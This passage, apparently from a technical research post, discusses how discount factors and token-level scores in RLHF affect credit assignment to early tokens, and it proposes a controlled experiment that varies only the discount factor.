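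To remove the link between the choice of a token and the scores of later tokens, a developer would need a discount factor of 0 and token-level scores that exclude each token's effect on later text. A score based on the answer's expected result, such as the log-ratios that Rafailov and colleagues studied, would bring the look-ahead back.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* compares ways of applying a penalty for repeated text. The penalty worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole answer, and with a low discount factor. That makes sense for a fault that lies in particular tokens, where penalizing earlier text mostly adds noise. A preference for one opening over another is different, because it depends on text the model has yet to write.

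None of these experiments isolates how much discounting later scores affects early tokens in RLHF. To do that, a researcher would have to train copies of one model with the same preference-based reward model and answers of equal length, vary only the discount factor, and measure the log-odds of the opening tokens in each copy.
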